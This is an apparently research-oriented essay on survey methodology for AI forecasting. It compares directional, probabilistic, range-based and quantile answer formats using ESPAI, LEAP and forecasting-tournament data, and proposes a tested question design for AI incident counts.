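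The median can also stay the same when opinions change. Every respondent also gets the question about five long-run outcomes, which gives human extinction as an example of the worst one. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10 percent fell from 48 percent to 38 percent, and the mean probability fell from 14 percent to 9 percent. The median was 5 percent in both years. Surveys of small risks should therefore report the share of answers above a few thresholds as well as the median.

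The mean of 9 percent is a sign that the format matters. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction or disempowerment, and the question is conditional on advanced AI arriving, so its mean should, if anything, be higher than the 16.2 percent for the first extinction question. It may be lower because respondents had to make five probabilities add up to 100, and the other four outcomes reminded them of what else could happen.

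Grace concludes that the median is robustly at least 5 percent across the versions. That is true of the wordings ESPAI tried, which changed the median by at most a factor of two. But all of them ask for percentages, and none shows people examples of rare events, so the results can't rule out the effect that Karger found.

### Ranges instead of exact numbers

A designer who doubts that respondents can distinguish 3 percent from 4 can offer ranges, but someone has to choose the boundaries.

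*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a March 2026 survey at Harvard of people attending a talk on the dangers of superintelligence. Kestin and Soares offered them seven ranges: under 5 percent, 5 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 80, 80 to 95 and above 95. Each range had a description, such as "roughly a coin flip" for 40 to 60. Among the 89 people who took the survey both before and after the event, the median first answer was 40 to 60 percent, compared with 5 percent in ESPAI.

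Kestin and Soares mention two possible reasons for this gap besides the ranges, the self-selected audience and the two years between the surveys. ESPAI's respondents were AI researchers, who may differ from the public in their knowledge and biases, and people answering the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

The ten invented answers from earlier show how much of the gap could come from converting numbers to ranges. Four of the ten are under 5 percent, five are from 5 to 20, and one is 50. Kestin and Soares calculate means by giving everyone in a range its midpoint, which here would be 2.5, 12.5 or 50 percent. The mean rises from 8.9 to about 12 percent, and the median from 5 to 12.5. The opinions haven't changed, but people who answered 5 now count as 12.5 because 5 is the bottom of their range. Since this conversion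 can't turn 5 into 50, the Harvard result must come mostly from the other differences, unless the list of options itself influenced people, for example by making the middle one look normal.

Midpoints also distort changes. After the event, the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Someone who moved from 39 to 41 percent would have added 20 points to the total, because the midpoint of their range rose from 30 to 50. Someone who moved from 41 to 59 would have added nothing, because they stayed in the same range. These errors may cancel out in a large sample, but only 35 of the 89 people changed their range.

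The lowest range causes the most trouble for small risks. If everyone in an audience thought the chance was one in a million, they would all tick "under 5 percent", and the midpoint method would give a mean of 2.5 percent, which is 25,000 times too high. An analyst can instead report bounds on the mean, in this case 0 and 5 percent, or report only the share of people in each range.

A comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking first for the order of magnitude, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and then narrowing it down. This works well for questions about catastrophes, but people often answer 1 or 10 percent, so those numbers make bad boundaries. The ranges below keep both numbers away from the edges and show each probability in two ways.

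| Range | Out of a million |
|---|---|
| Under 0.003 percent | Fewer than 30 |
| 0.003 to just under 0.03 percent | 30 to 299 |
| 0.03 to just under 0.3 percent | 300 to 2,999 |
| 0.3 to just under 3 percent | 3,000 to 29,999 |
| 3 to just under 30 percent | 30,000 to 299,999 |
| 30 percent or more | 300,000 or more |

The ordinary midpoint is a poor summary of ranges this wide. The midpoint of 0.3 to 3 percent is 1.65, but in terms of ratios the middle is close to 1 percent, which is about three times the lower end and a third of the upper end. A follow-up box asking for a number within the chosen range would make midpoints unnecessary. This list may also pull answers down, since four of its six ranges lie below 3 percent, whereas the Harvard list may pull them up. No list is neutral, so researchers should try at least two if their conclusions depend on the level of risk.

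### Spreading 100 points over levels of harm

Ranges can also describe the size of an outcome, with respondents saying how likely each one is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts and 24 risks, does this for harm over the five years to 2030. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels:

- negligible
- minor
- substantial, for example 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million
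- severe, for example up to 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion
- catastrophic, for example more than 1 million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of the group's previous answers and the comments. Seeing these can clear up misunderstandings, but it also means the final answers are not 272 independent judgments. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people behind each result ranged from 34 to 163.

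They did this for two cases. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue as before, without further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

| Mean probability of catastrophic harm | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
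|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Risks at 10 percent or more | 18 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The estimates for all 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or more even with mitigations. These are much higher than LEAP's median of 0.3 percent for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, but LEAP's catastrophe has to kill more than about 800 million people, while a financial loss of $100 billion is enough in this survey. At the 2025 rate of nearly $21 billion a year, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would pass $100 billion within five years, so an expert's estimate depends heavily on how much of such losses she attributes to AI and whether she adds them up over several years.

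The figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise, as they do in ESPAI. Someone with no view could give each of the five levels 20 points, much as people write 50 percent to mean "no idea", and this would put catastrophe at 20 percent. If half of the experts did this and the other half answered 1 percent, the mean would be 10.5 percent, just above the 10 percent mark. Nothing suggests that so many did, but a designer could check by counting even splits.

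The boundaries between severity levels also matter. The catastrophic level first began at a loss of $10 billion, but in pilot tests Saeri and colleagues raised this to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. Two experts who both forecast that loss could give different answers if one counts it as severe and the other as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues say that 10 percent is only a reference level, and that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it.

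They also score the levels from 1 to 5 and report the mean severity. Dangerous capabilities and competition both score 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe differ by 5 percentage points. A score of 3.5 could come from an even split between "substantial" and "severe", with no chance of catastrophe, or from a 62.5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 37.5 percent chance of negligible harm. Converting the levels to dollars wouldn't help much, because the top level covers losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. A 20 percent chance of catastrophe would add $20 billion to the expected loss if the catastrophe cost $100 billion, and $2 trillion if it cost $10 trillion.

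The comparison between the two cases is more reliable than the levels, because the same experts used the same definitions for both. Experts expected every risk to be less severe with mitigations. The risks that fell the most had started high and had more room to fall, so the drop of about 10 points for dangerous capabilities doesn't show that they are easier to reduce than other risks. Readers also can't add up the figures for the 18 risks to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap and one event, such as a cyberattack by a highly capable AI, could count under several of them. A designer who wants that probability needs to ask for it separately.

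## Measuring what coarse answers lose and what numbers reveal

Replacing a number with a range, a level of harm or a direction discards detail, but that detail may not have been informative. If a respondent who types 83 percent would just as readily have answered 70 or 95, recording only "higher" loses little. Researchers can measure the loss by waiting for the outcomes and scoring each forecast twice, once as the person gave it and once after rounding.

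### The Brier score and the cost of a category

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60 percent scores (1 - 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a variant that adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so its scores run from 0 to 2.

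Both versions reward honesty. If an event has probability q and a forecaster states p, her expected score is:

q(1 - p)² + (1 - q)p² = q(1 - q) + (p - q)²

She can't influence q(1 - q), which depends only on the event. The other term is zero only if p equals q, so she should state the probability she believes.

Suppose two forecasters each answer many questions about whether some count will rise. One always says 55 percent and the other always says 95. Both are well calibrated, so the count rises in 55 percent of the first forecaster's questions and 95 percent of the second's. On a directional form, both would tick "higher" every time. An analyst who has only the ticks can do no better than to assign every question a 75 percent chance, the average of the two forecasts.

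| Forecaster | Expected score with her own number | Expected score with 75 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 0.2475 | 0.2875 |
| 95 percent | 0.0475 | 0.0875 |
| Average | 0.1475 | 0.1875 |

The average score worsens by 0.04, or 27 percent. This increase is the variance within the category, since each forecaster's probability is 0.2 from the average and 0.2² is 0.04. If they had said 70 and 80 percent, the score would have worsened by only 0.0025. An analyst who took "higher" to mean certainty would do worse, with an average score of 0.25, the same as always answering 50 percent.

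*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains how to split an average Brier score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Nobody can change the uncertainty. Reliability shows how well the stated probabilities match what happens, and resolution improves when a forecaster sorts events into more categories. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.1875, the reliability is perfect, and the 0.04 is the resolution lost by using the single category "higher".

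The loss depends on the two forecasters being calibrated. If both were right 75 percent of the time, the difference between 55 and 95 would carry no information, and replacing their numbers with 75 would improve the average score by 0.04. If they were right 65 and 85 percent of the time, the original numbers and the average would all be 10 points off and would score equally well. In this example, numbers beat the category only if more than half of the difference in stated confidence is real.

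### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The best evidence on whether people meet that standard comes from geopolitics. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had a "fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed this vaguely.

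They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a series of tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The tournaments asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The data covered 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions by 1,832 people, each of whom made at least 25 forecasts in a year.

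Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its category. With two categories, for example, anything above 50 percent became 75. They then compared each group's Brier score on each question before and after rounding. The table shows the average percentage by which rounding worsened the score, with the figure for the median question in brackets.

| Group | Average score before rounding | 7 equal categories | 3 categories | 2 categories |
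|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9 (1.2) | 11.8 (7.3) | 31.4 (22.1) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5 (0.2) | 5.9 (3.6) | 15.0 (9.9) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3 (2.4) | 17.8 (11.0) | 48.6 (30.1) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4 (10.2) | 236.1 (54.7) | 562.0 (141.7) |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding. Their average losses exaggerate the effect, because many of their scores were already close to zero. For example, someone who gives 2 percent to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding her answer to 25 percent raises this to 0.0625, which is 156 times as much but still a good score. The medians are a better guide, and they show the same order.

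Using very few categories caused most of the loss in accuracy. Seven categories reduced the whole group's accuracy by about 2 percent, and the seven unequal ranges that US intelligence guidelines recommend reduced it by only 0.7 percent. Friedman and colleagues consider these losses important because governments make so many forecasts, and most of the losses are statistically reliable. But it is encouraging for survey designers that seven categories kept nearly all of the accuracy for everyone except the superforecasters.

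Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories each person could use before further detail stopped making a detectable difference. The average was 11.3 for superforecasters. One of their regressions implies about 3.6 for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster. That figure is probably too low, because small losses are hard to detect in one person's forecasts. A one-hour training course raised the number by about 0.65, and teamwork raised it by about 0.4 to 0.5. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no measurable difference once the analysis took accuracy into account.

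Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in forecasts of mass killing, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The superforecasters' results fit this. Rounding their forecasts of 14 percent or less to the middle of that range made them 32 percent worse on the median question. But for all forecasters together, the same rounding slightly improved the median score. Many ordinary forecasters' small numbers were apparently too extreme, which is a reason for caution about untrained respondents who answer 0.1 percent.

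### From geopolitics to long-range AI questions

These results are of limited use for designing an AI survey. Nobody in the tournament answered on a coarse scale; Friedman and colleagues rounded the numbers afterwards. People who see only three options may think less carefully than people who have to produce a number, or more people may be willing to answer.

The time horizon is a bigger problem, because people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar losses for shorter and longer horizons, but none of the questions ran for decades. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Forecasting skill therefore declines over longer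 horizons, and ESPAI's questions cover events that may be 10,000 or more days away.

The tournament's forecasters were also volunteers who answered dozens of questions, revised their answers and learned how they had done. ESPAI respondents fill in one form in about 16 minutes and get no feedback. The forecasters most similar to them were the untrained people who worked alone, though they still had far more practice. This group lost 6 percent with three categories and 0.5 percent with seven.

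The study measures only the loss of detail about forecasters' confidence. A directional answer to the incident question also omits the size of the change, and rounding yes-or-no forecasts can't show how much that omission matters.

Newer research covers longer periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. Friedman's results probably apply reasonably well to next year's incident count, but they offer almost no guidance on the chance of extinction by 2100 because nobody has a record of such forecasts to score.

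### Right direction, wrong size

Recent AI forecasts show that a prediction can get the direction right and still be far off. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reported that the best model solved none of the test's hard problems, so the score could only rise. LEAP's median expert forecast a score of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 soon reached 33 percent. Anyone who ticked "higher" would have been right, even if they expected the score to reach only 10 percent in 2030.

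The miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems. The four leading models had each solved one of them at the time of the question, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

Epoch AI made a broader comparison when it reviewed a survey by the website AI Digest on what would happen in 2025. The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The starting scores below include those of o3, an OpenAI model announced while the survey was open.

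| Quantity | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
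| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

All seven quantities rose by more than 10 percent, so the forecasters would have got all seven right on a three-way question that counted changes within 10 percent as "about the same". Their numeric forecasts were very accurate on two benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about nine times the actual rise in public concern. A government that trusted the Cybench forecast would have been slow to strengthen its defences, while one that trusted the forecast of public concern would have prepared for a political reaction that didn't come.

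The same survey asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and 65 percent for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the forecasts show that the CBRN increase was the least expected. Many forecasters doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons.

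The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covers a longer period. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
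| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad, these answers give Brier scores of 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, where 1 is the worst possible score. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), no AI system with a gold-level result in 2025 had solved that year's hardest problem, but several achieved a perfect 42 out of 42 in July 2026. Participants overestimated carbon capture, however, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01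 million.

Answers to a LEAP question about mathematics show how widely people can differ in their numbers while agreeing on the direction. The question, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, one of which had already been solved. Aigazine reports forecasts of 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of forecasts for 2040 were 81 percent or more and the bottom quarter were 30 percent or less.

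If the 2030 question resolves as yes, so does the 2040 question. A forecast of 20 percent on the 2030 question then scores 0.64, and forecasts of 81 percent and 30 percent on the 2040 question score 0.04 and 0.49. A question about whether AI would get better at mathematics would have put all these people in the same category.

### When the direction is the steadier part

Numeric answers can also be less informative than they look. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend algorithm. When the 2027 total comes out, a designer who collected 80 forecasts of the incident count should therefore check whether their median was more accurate than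 362 (no change) and about 870 (continued growth), because forecasts that do no better than the trend add little.

People sometimes give a number with hardly any thought. Epoch AI suspects that many people who forecast public concern about technology picked a round figure like 1 or 2 percent because they expected a small increase. They got the direction right, but the number misrepresented how much they knew. In the earlier example, random errors of about 20 percentage points in the forecasters' answers of 55 and 95 percent would add 0.04 to the expected score, which would cancel the numbers' advantage over the category.

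Wording can distort results more than noise does because it shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. Answers to ESPAI's two timing formats differ by 17 years, and titotal showed that LEAP's 23 percent for rapid progress was not a probability of rapid progress. Comparisons between risks may hold even when the estimates themselves are unreliable. When members of the public switched from percentages to "1 in X", their answers fell by a factor of more than half a million, but they still put extinction from any cause at about twice the risk from AI alone. Either version is therefore enough for learning which risk people consider larger, but not for estimating the size of the risk.

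Directional answers also have a weakness, because changing the range that counts as "the same" can turn a majority for "higher" into a minority. But they are less sensitive than numeric answers to errors in the baseline. The AI Digest survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion for revenue relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have answered about $14 billion with the old figure and $19 billion with the new one, but would have ticked "higher" in both cases.

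Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust either. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy so far and their beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. So survey designers can't yet use respondents' scores on incident counts to decide whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe deserves more weight.

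### A small revision in LEAP

Numbers are particularly useful when a survey repeats a question, as LEAP did with its question about the level of AI's impact on society by 2040. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports how superforecasters' and the public's answers changed.

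| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of 0.20 is small, equal to an expert moving 20 percentage points from level 7 to level 8. But if the institute had asked only whether AI's impact in 2040 would be higher than, lower than or about the same as today's, nearly all panelists would presumably have said "higher" both times, and the results would have shown no change.

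A three-way summary of the revisions would also have missed most of this. Between the two surveys, 15 percent of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, 11 percent lowered it by that much and 74 percent stayed within one point. If changes of up to one point count as "the same", the balance is +4 percentage points (15 minus 11). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, that would be about 40 people moving up and 29 moving down, a difference that chance could easily produce.

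The full answers are stronger evidence that opinion moved. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from level 7 to level 8. Sarma and colleagues suggest that asking the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Here, it rules out a change in participants as the reason the averages for experts and superforecasters rose. The public's average hardly moved, so it is less likely that repeating the question pushed answers up by itself.

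Another question from the 2026 survey shows how quickly numeric answers can become informative. Panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. A new result on 8 May raised it to 3.1 hours, so 84 percent of the expected rise had happened in 18 days. Directional answers would have shown only that "higher" was correct.

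### The formats side by side

The table compares what each kind of answer provides if the question has a clear definition and a resolution rule.

| Format | Size of the change | One person's confidence | Disagreement between people | Effort | Later scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional answer | Only whether it falls outside the same-band | None | About direction only | A few seconds | Right or wrong |
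| No-estimate answer | None | None, unless a follow-up asks for the reason | Share of people who decline | A few seconds | None |
| Probability | Only relative to one threshold | Yes, for that event | About likelihood | Moderate, but high for very small risks | Brier score |
| Dates for 10, 50 and 90 percent | None, but shows timing | Yes | About timing | High | Possible, but may take decades |
| Point estimate | Yes | None | About size | Moderate | Distance from the outcome |
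| Quantiles | Yes | Yes | About size and confidence | High | Distance, and how often ranges contain the outcome |

The AI Digest survey suggests that quantiles take effort to give. It let respondents add a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome, but only 35 to 39 percent gave a valid one, depending on the question. These ranges contained the true value 87 percent of the time for SWE-Bench Verified but only 58 percent of the time for revenue, so respondents were much too sure of their revenue forecasts. Neither a point estimate nor the average that the Carlson-Parkin method derives from directional answers can show this overconfidence.

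Scoring a directional answer as if it were a probability is unfair to the respondent. Suppose a researcher gives the incident count a 60 percent chance of being higher, 30 percent of being about the same and 10 percent of being lower, and these are the true odds. On the Brier variant that runs from 0 to 2, her expected score is 0.54. If an analyst treats her tick next to "higher" as 100 percent, her expected score becomes 0.80, which is worse than the 0.67 she would get for putting a third on each option without knowing anything. It is better to report how many people ticked the right answer and use the Brier score only for people who gave probabilities.

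*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* reports a tournament that filled in missing forecasts with equal probabilities. A designer could do the same for everyone who chose "no estimate", giving them a score of 0.67, but this would assign them a forecast they declined to make. For the incident question, that forecast would give a one in three chance that the 2027 count falls to 325 or fewer, which few people would believe after two years of growth above 50 percent.

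## Combining the formats and testing them before use

A short questionnaire can combine several of these formats, since none of them records everything a designer may want to know. Nobody has to answer more than three questions, and everyone starts with the easy one about direction. People who have an expectation then add numbers, and people who don't can say why.

### A question set for the incident count

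For the AI Incident Database's 2027 total, the questions could be:

1. Everyone: "The 2026 AI Index gives 362 recorded AI incidents for 2025. Which outcome do you think is most likely for the 2027 number in the 2028 AI Index?" The options are "higher (399 or more)", "about the same (326 to 398)", "lower (325 or fewer)" and "no estimate".
2. A random half of those who choose a direction: "How likely is each outcome? Your three answers should add up to 100 percent." There is a blank each for higher, about the same and lower.
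3. The other half of those who choose a direction: "Please enter three numbers of incidents. I see a 10 percent chance that the 2027 count will be below __, a 50 percent chance that it will be below __, and a 90 percent chance that it will be below __."
4. Those who choose "no estimate": "What is the main reason?" The options are too little knowledge, an unclear question, reasons that balance, too little time, a belief that nobody can make a defensible estimate, and another reason.
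5. The same people: "If you are willing to give a rough range for the 2027 count, what would it be? From __ to __." They can leave this blank.

The instruction that a rough expectation is enough belongs under question 1, together with the rule for what happens if the 2028 AI Index gives no number.

The words "most likely" in question 1 prevent ambiguity. Suppose a researcher gives "higher" a 40 percent chance, "about the same" 35 percent and "lower" 25 percent. Her most likely outcome is "higher", but her median falls within "about the same". Without those words, she could honestly choose either option.

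Question 2 shows how sure people are. In the invented sample, 80 people chose a direction, so 40 of them would get this question. Suppose 24 of the 40 ticked "higher", 12 "about the same" and 4 "lower". Among those who ticked "higher", 15 put the chance of a higher count at 55 percent and 9 put it at 90 percent. Everyone who ticked "about the same" put it at 30 percent, and everyone who ticked "lower" put it at 10 percent. The average probability of a higher count is then 51 percent, although 60 percent of the group ticked "higher". A designer who has both figures is much less likely to report one as the other.

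Question 3 shows the size of the expected change, so it separates someone who expects 420 incidents from someone who expects 870. Giving each person only one of these two questions keeps the survey short. If a respondent gets both questions, ticks "higher" and then enters 380 as her middle number, the form can show her both answers and let her change either. It shouldn't require a change, because the two answers can be compatible.

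Question 5 can narrow the bounds left by the missing answers. Suppose 7 of the 20 people who gave no estimate enter a range. Four of the ranges lie entirely at 399 or above, one lies entirely below 399, and two cross that line. The share of the whole sample that expects a higher count is then between 52 and 67 percent, instead of between 48 and 68. The ranges are weak evidence, since the question doesn't say how sure people should be that the count will fall within them. The report should keep them separate from the forecasts, because the people who gave them had just declined to make a forecast.

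### How the direction may affect the number

Asking for the direction first can distort the numeric answers. Respondents have seen 362, 399 and 326 before they reach question 3, and some will start from one of those numbers and adjust it too little. A researcher who would have said 600 may say 450 because "399 or more" made 450 look like a big rise. People also like to be consistent, so someone who has ticked "higher" may avoid giving a middle number below 399 even if she has second thoughts.

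There is little evidence on how strongly anchoring affects AI experts' answers. The closest is the gap in ESPAI between respondents' dates for when machines could do all tasks and all occupations. Grace and colleagues think this gap may come partly from the questions asked before the one about occupations. But the two questions also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure anchoring.

Giving the baseline of 362 is worth the risk, because respondents who don't know it may have a different series in mind. The limits of the "same" band are less useful to someone about to enter numbers. A designer who cares most about the numbers can therefore ask question 3 first and work out the direction from the answers, but some people who would have ticked "higher" may give up when they see three blanks.

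### Think-aloud tests

Before trying the questions on hundreds of people, the designer should watch a few people answer them. AI Impacts asked test respondents to take ESPAI while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they were choosing their answers. For the questions that were new in 2023, AI Impacts held several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others, and refined the wording between rounds.

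The interviewer should explain as little as possible, since real respondents will have nobody to ask. With the incident questions, a tester might say "more incidents, so AI is getting more dangerous" and tick "higher". She is thinking about harm, and might answer differently if she noticed the word "recorded". Another might enter 800, 520 and 380 in question 3, which would mean he has read "below" as "above". A third might say "probably around 500, but I'm no expert" and then choose "no estimate", which would mean the instruction about rough expectations isn't working. The designer then rewrites the question and tries it on new people, because the old testers already know what it is supposed to mean.

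A few interviews are enough to find common misreadings. If 20 percent of respondents would misread a question, the chance that at least one of eight testers misreads it is 83 percent (1 - 0.8⁸). The chance falls to 34 percent if only 5 percent would misread it. But eight interviews can't show how common a misreading is, and people probably take more care with an interviewer listening than when they fill in a form alone. Graduate students are also easier to recruit than professors or company researchers, who may know different things about incidents than students do.

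Interviews can also miss problems that appear only when someone compares two versions. One tester may answer ESPAI's fixed-years question sensibly, and another may do the same with the fixed-probabilities question, but neither interview would reveal that the dates from the two groups of respondents are 17 years apart.

### A split ballot on direction and number

To measure how the format affects the results, the designer needs a split ballot. One random half of the sample could begin with question 1, and the other half with a version of question 3 that adds a "no estimate" option and doesn't mention direction or the same-band. Everything else, including the invitation, baseline and source, has to be the same for both halves.

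Random assignment matters because, without it, people who get different formats usually differ in other ways too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports high answers in the Harvard survey. These could come from the ranges, the audience, the wording or the later date, and the data can't show how much each contributed.

AI Impacts ran a good experiment on payment in 2023. It put about 20,000 email addresses in random order, offered the first 1,003 people payment and the next 1,003 none, and compared how many replied. After four days it decided to pay everyone $50. Katja Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that its 2022 tests of logos and affiliations were not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation and concentrating on versions that looked promising. The response rates for the different logos were similar, but it is hard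 to conclude anything more precise.

The designer should choose the main outcome, such as the share of people who choose "no estimate", before seeing any answers. Other outcomes might include the share who expect at least 399 incidents, the number who abandon the survey and, in 2028, the accuracy of the forecasts. If the formats made no difference and the designer tested ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent level, the designer would still have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

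Researchers can change a plan for good reasons if they disclose the change. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) explain why they came to prefer a different method from the one they had registered for combining the forecasts in their 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. They also ran the original method, and the two gave very similar years for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI.

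To compare the two halves, the analyst has to convert numbers into directions, because directions can't be converted into numbers. For example, a middle number of 399 or more counts as "higher". The researcher who gave 40, 35 and 25 percent would count as "higher" in one half and "about the same" in the other, so a small gap between the halves may mean nothing.

No published experiment seems to have randomly given some AI experts a directional question and others a numeric version of it. The closest are comparisons between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, such as ESPAI's. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison in 2019 and found that people who saw fixed probabilities gave timelines 57 percent shorter. All of these versions ask for numbers, so it remains unclear whether asking AI experts for a number makes them more likely to decline than asking for a direction, or whether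 directional and numeric questions would give the same majority.

### How many people the test needs

The number of people depends mainly on how small a difference the designer wants to detect. If p and q are the shares choosing "no estimate" in the two versions, the number needed per version is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)] / (p - q)²

The constant 7.85 comes from choosing a significance level of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent. This significance level means the test will wrongly find a difference one time in twenty if the versions don't differ. This power means the test will detect the difference four times out of five if it is real.

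For a fall from 20 percent to 10 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 people per version. The table rounds the results and also shows the total number of invitations needed for both versions at ESPAI's response rates of 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024.

| Share choosing "no estimate" | People per version | Invitations at 15 percent | Invitations at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
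| 20 and 5 percent | 75 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 20 and 10 percent | 200 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 and 30 percent | 290 | 3,900 | 5,800 |
| 20 and 15 percent | 900 | 12,000 | 18,000 |

Detecting a 10-point rise takes more respondents than detecting a fall of the same size, because shares nearer to 50 percent vary more by chance. The designer should choose a sample large enough to detect the rise, since asking for numbers could easily discourage people from answering.

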